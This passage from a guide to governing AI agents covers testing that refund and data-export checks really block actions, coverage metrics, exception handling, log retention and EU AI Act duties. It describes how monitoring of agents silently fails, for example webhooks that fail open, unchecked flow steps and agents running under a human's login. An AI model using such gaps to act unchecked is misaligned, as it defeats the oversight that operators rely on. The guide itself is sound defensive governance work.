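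Blocking starts with the high-risk agents because a missed violation does the most harm there. There are also fewer of these agents, and each has a named owner who can respond when something breaks. The retailer may never need to block anything at the low-risk level. *Control 1.8*, part of an independent guide to governing agents at US financial firms, accepts log-only protection for personal agents but requires blocking for shared and customer-facing ones.

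### Testing that a check is live

A settings page that shows a check as "on" doesn't prove that the check stops anything. The retailer can find out with a test order that it placed itself, so that if the test fails, the money returns to its own account:

1. A tester asks the agent to refund $150 on the test order, and no manager approves it.
2. The tester confirms that the agent couldn't issue the refund.
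3. The tester finds the decision in the log, with the agent, the amount, the rule's version and the result.
4. The tester opens the order in the payment system and confirms that no money moved.
5. The tester asks for a $5 refund, which must go through.

The log entry matters because the model might have followed its instructions and never proposed the refund, in which case the conversation looks like a success even though the check never ran. A test agent with no instructions about refund limits is more likely to propose the refund. The last step catches a broken refund tool, which would pass the first four steps if the check logged its decision before the tool failed.

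The retailer has to test the payment system's own limit separately, by sending it a $150 refund directly from the agent's account. Otherwise the earlier check stops every test refund, and the retailer never learns whether the payment system would have refused it. To test the records rule, the tester can ask the agent to email a fictional customer's record to an outside mailbox that the retailer owns, then confirm that the mailbox stays empty.

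*Control 1.8 Troubleshooting*, from the same guide for financial firms, describes several failures that such tests would reveal. One involves Defender's protection for Copilot Studio, which has one switch in Microsoft's security portal and another in the Power Platform admin centre. If only one switch is on, the dashboard may still list the agents, but no alerts appear. The guide recommends sending a test agent a prompt that Defender should block, and looking for the event in Defender's log within 15 minutes.

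A wrong credential can also silently disable a webhook. The checking service rejects every request from Copilot Studio as unauthorised, and Copilot Studio treats each rejection as an error. If the administrator has left the error setting on "allow", every tool call goes ahead unchecked.

A check may be on even when a log entry is missing. *Control 1.8* warns that blocked prompts may not appear consistently in Defender's searchable event data, and says Microsoft has acknowledged the problem. The tester should also look in the company's audit log and the checking service's own log.

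The retailer should repeat the tests after every platform update and after any change to a rule, connector or credential. Vendors can change a hosted platform without the customer noticing, so an automatic daily test is safer than relying on announcements.

### Finding the actions that no check saw

A checking service's log doesn't include calls that never reached it. To estimate coverage, the retailer can take every change that agents made in the receiving systems in a week and look for a matching decision in the log. Toyoda and colleagues similarly compared each control's records with a separate monitor. Matching is easy if the records share a transaction number. Otherwise, the retailer can use the agent's account, the order, the amount and the approximate time.

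Suppose the payment system and customer database record 10,000 changes by agents, and 9,200 have a matching decision:

```
coverage = 9,200 / 10,000 = 92%
```

Someone then has to explain the other 800. The breakdown might look like this:

| Explanation | Changes | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's environment has no connection to the checking service | 430 | Connect it |
| A fixed flow made the change in a step that the platform doesn't submit for checking | 210 | Put the rule inside the flow |
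| The check ran, but a retry changed the transaction number | 120 | Correct the matching |
| Nobody knows | 40 | Investigate these first, and suspend the agent if they continue |

Correcting the matching raises coverage to 93.2%. The 9,200 matched changes also need a second look, because some may have happened despite a "deny" decision. That would be more serious than a gap in the records, since it would mean the check ran but failed to stop the action, perhaps because someone left the rule in report-only mode.

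The estimate also misses any agent that works under its maker's login. The retailer can find some of these agents by searching for employAccounts that change records at three in the morning, or faster than a person could type. For the records rule, the retailer should match decisions against the mail server's log of outgoing messages, since sending an email may not change any record.

### Four measures and how they mislead

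| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Agents' actions with a matching decision, divided by all their actions in the receiving systems | Many checked but harmless actions can hide a few unchecked payments |
| Wrongful blocks | Legitimate calls that the check stopped, divided by all legitimate calls | Makers who give up don't complain, and one mistake counts five times if the agent tries five times |
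| Missed violations | Violations found in a reviewed sample of allowed calls, divided by the size of the sample | Violations are so rare that a sample usually contains none |
| Time to apply a new rule everywhere | From finance's decision until the last platform enforces the new rule | An average hides the slowest platform, and "everywhere" includes only the platforms that the retailer knows about |

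Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 changes are refunds and all 800 unmatched changes are among them. Overall coverage is still 92%, but coverage of refunds is only 20%. The retailer should therefore report coverage separately for each high-risk tool.

Because false alarms can outnumber correct blocks when violations are rare, reviewers should also report the share of blocks that were mistaken.

Missed violations are the hardest to measure. If ten calls in a million break a rule and the check misses all ten, a random sample of 1,000 calls has about a 1% chance of containing one. Reviewers can improve their chances by sampling calls that make payments or send data outside the organization. They can also plant known violations and count how many get through, although this tests the check only against violations the testers thought of.

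The last measure should be timed until a test refund fails, not until an administrator saves the new setting. If finance lowers the limit to $75, a tester can request an $80 refund on each platform. A central engine might enforce the change in five minutes while a forgotten script still allows $100 three weeks later, in which case the result to report is three weeks.

The retailer should read the four figures together, because a team that has to improve only one can do it by making another worse. Blocking every refund, for example, would reduce missed violations to zero but also stop legitimate refunds.

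### What makers need when a rule blocks their agent

A maker who sees only "request failed" will probably suspect a fault and try again. A useful message names the rule, the fact that triggered it and a permitted alternative:

```
Blocked: email to orders@supplier.example
Rule: records rule, version 3
Why: the agent read a customer record earlier in this conversation
Instead: use the fixed stock enquiry, or request an exception
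Decision number: 70418
```

This message should go to the maker, not the person chatting with the agent. An outsider who learned exactly which fact triggered the block could use it to adjust the next attempt. A customer needs to know only that the request didn't go through and that an employee will look at it.

Requests for exceptions should go to the rule's owner, because a maker's own manager may care more about getting the agent working. Suppose finance agrees that the furniture agent may refund up to $300 per order while a supplier replaces a batch of faulty tables. The exception should list the agent, the tool, the new limit, the reason, the approver and an expiry date, say 31 January 2027. The policy engine should check that date whenever it evaluates a call, so that the exception ends without anyone having to remember it. The maker should get a warning two weeks before the exception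 expires, or the agent may start holding refunds unexpectedly.

*Control 1.8* assigns the register of exceptions to the AI governance lead, who can also spot patterns in the requests. If six departments want the same exception, the rule probably needs changing.

Strict controls may also push makers towards products that the company doesn't monitor. Gourab Basu's warning about people bypassing manual review is consistent with this, but it isn't a measurement. The retailer can check its own records for the effect by counting new consents to outside agent builders in the month before and the month after a rule starts blocking, and comparing the departments that the rule affects with those it doesn't. The count will be too low, because an employee who pastes data into a personal account leaves no consent record.

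### What to record and how long to keep it

For each decision, the log should contain:

- the time, the platform, the agent and, if known, the user
- the tool and the inputs that the rule tested
- facts from other systems, such as the order's unapproved total
- the rule's version, its result and the answer that the platform received
- for an approval, who gave it and what they saw
- the receiving system's transaction number

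The retailer also needs to keep old versions of its rules, expired exceptions, test results and a history of settings changes. Without the old rules, an auditor can't tell whether a $90 refund was within the limit on the day the agent paid it.

A decision log that leaves out customer data and stores only a conversation ID is useful only while the conversation still exists. The platform should therefore keep conversations for as long as the retailer may need the decisions, and the retailer should check that it does. According to *Control 1.8 Troubleshooting*, Defender's searchable event data lasts 30 days by default and doesn't satisfy the record-keeping rules for US financial firms. A companion tool to *Control 1.8* keeps records of blocked events for 90 days to two years, depending on the agent's risk zone.

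Someone should also practise retrieving the records. In Microsoft's audit log, Copilot Studio conversations are stored under the record type `CopilotInteraction`. A search for `CopilotStudio` returns nothing and gives no error, so an investigator could wrongly conclude that nobody used the agent. A simple search also stops at 5,000 rows. Some events about filtered content go to a separate logging service, which an administrator has to connect to each agent. Any of these events that occur before the service is connected are lost.

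After an incident, investigators should save the evidence before anyone repairs the fault, because switching a setting off and on can overwrite the record of its original state. The troubleshooting guide lists thirteen items to capture first, including the state of both Defender switches, the webhook's credentials, the exported logs and the list of people who could have changed the settings. The last item is a list of checksums, short codes calculated from each file's contents, which the company can use later to show that nobody altered the files.

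### When EU law treats an agent as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act sets its own logging requirements, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. This classification is different from the retailer's three levels. Some systems qualify because they are part of a regulated product, for example as a machine's safety component. For most office agents, the relevant part is Annex III, which covers uses in eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement.

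The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that only the uses listed under each area count, and a system's intended purpose determines whether it falls under one of them. An agent that refunds broken lamps matches none of these uses, so it is very unlikely to be high-risk under the Act, even though the retailer puts it in the highest level.

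The reverse can also happen. Suppose someone in human resources builds an agent that ranks job applicants and shows the ranking to the colleague who asked for it. If all its users may already open the applications, the retailer's own procedure rates the agent low, but ranking applicants is a high-risk use under the Act. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), from the law-firm blog Data Protection Report, gives other examples from the guidelines. An agent that assigns work according to employees' reliability scores is high-risk, but one that assigns it by location or availability isn't.

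Adding human approval doesn't change the classification. The Commission also treats linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so splitting the ranking agent in two wouldn't change it either. Some narrow or preparatory tasks are exempt, such as extracting details from CVs or scheduling interviews. A company that relies on this exemption has to document its reasoning and register the system, and the exemption never covers a system that profiles people.

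The guidelines are not binding, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page describes them as a draft open for consultation until 23 July 2026. A policy engine can't decide whether an agent is high-risk, because that depends on judging what the agent is for. Each owner should therefore state in the registry whether the agent evaluates people for jobs, promotion, credit or any other use on the list.

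The Act places its heaviest duties on a system's provider, usually its developer, and lighter ones on the deployer that uses it. Data Protection Report, a law firm's blog, says that a company can become a provider by creating an agent for a high-risk purpose, such as sifting CVs. On a low-code platform, one employee could do that in an afternoon. The company would then have to produce technical documentation, manage risks, complete a conformity assessment and register the system. The blog recommends technical controls to prevent this, and the retailer could start by blocking its recruitment system's connector outside the high-risk environment group.

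### What the law requires, and from when

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, a copy of the Act's text, says that a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it operates. TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk* suggests that a time-stamped entry for every allowed or denied call can help meet this requirement. Those entries may not be enough, since the ranking agent could rank a colleague unfairly without making any call that a rule would check.

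According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, especially those on personal data, provide otherwise. Defender's 30-day default would be too short. Deployers must also monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. Before using such a system at work, employers must inform affected workers and their representatives. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk, as the Act defines it, must suspend use and notify the provider or distributor and the authorities.

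The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product-safety law. The EU published this amendment on 24 July 2026, and it took effect on 27 July. Articles published before then, such as TechTarget's, give the old date of 2 August 2026. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Act's remaining transparency duties still applied from 2 August 2026. One of these, telling people that they are dealing with an AI system unless that is obvious, matters for the retailer's support agent.

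Under the amended law, if a high-risk agent is already in use before its compliance date, the duties generally apply only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Makers can change a low-code agent in minutes. If the ranking agent gets a new tool in 2028, the retailer may have to show a regulator what changed and when, which it can do only if it kept dated copies of the agent's configuration.
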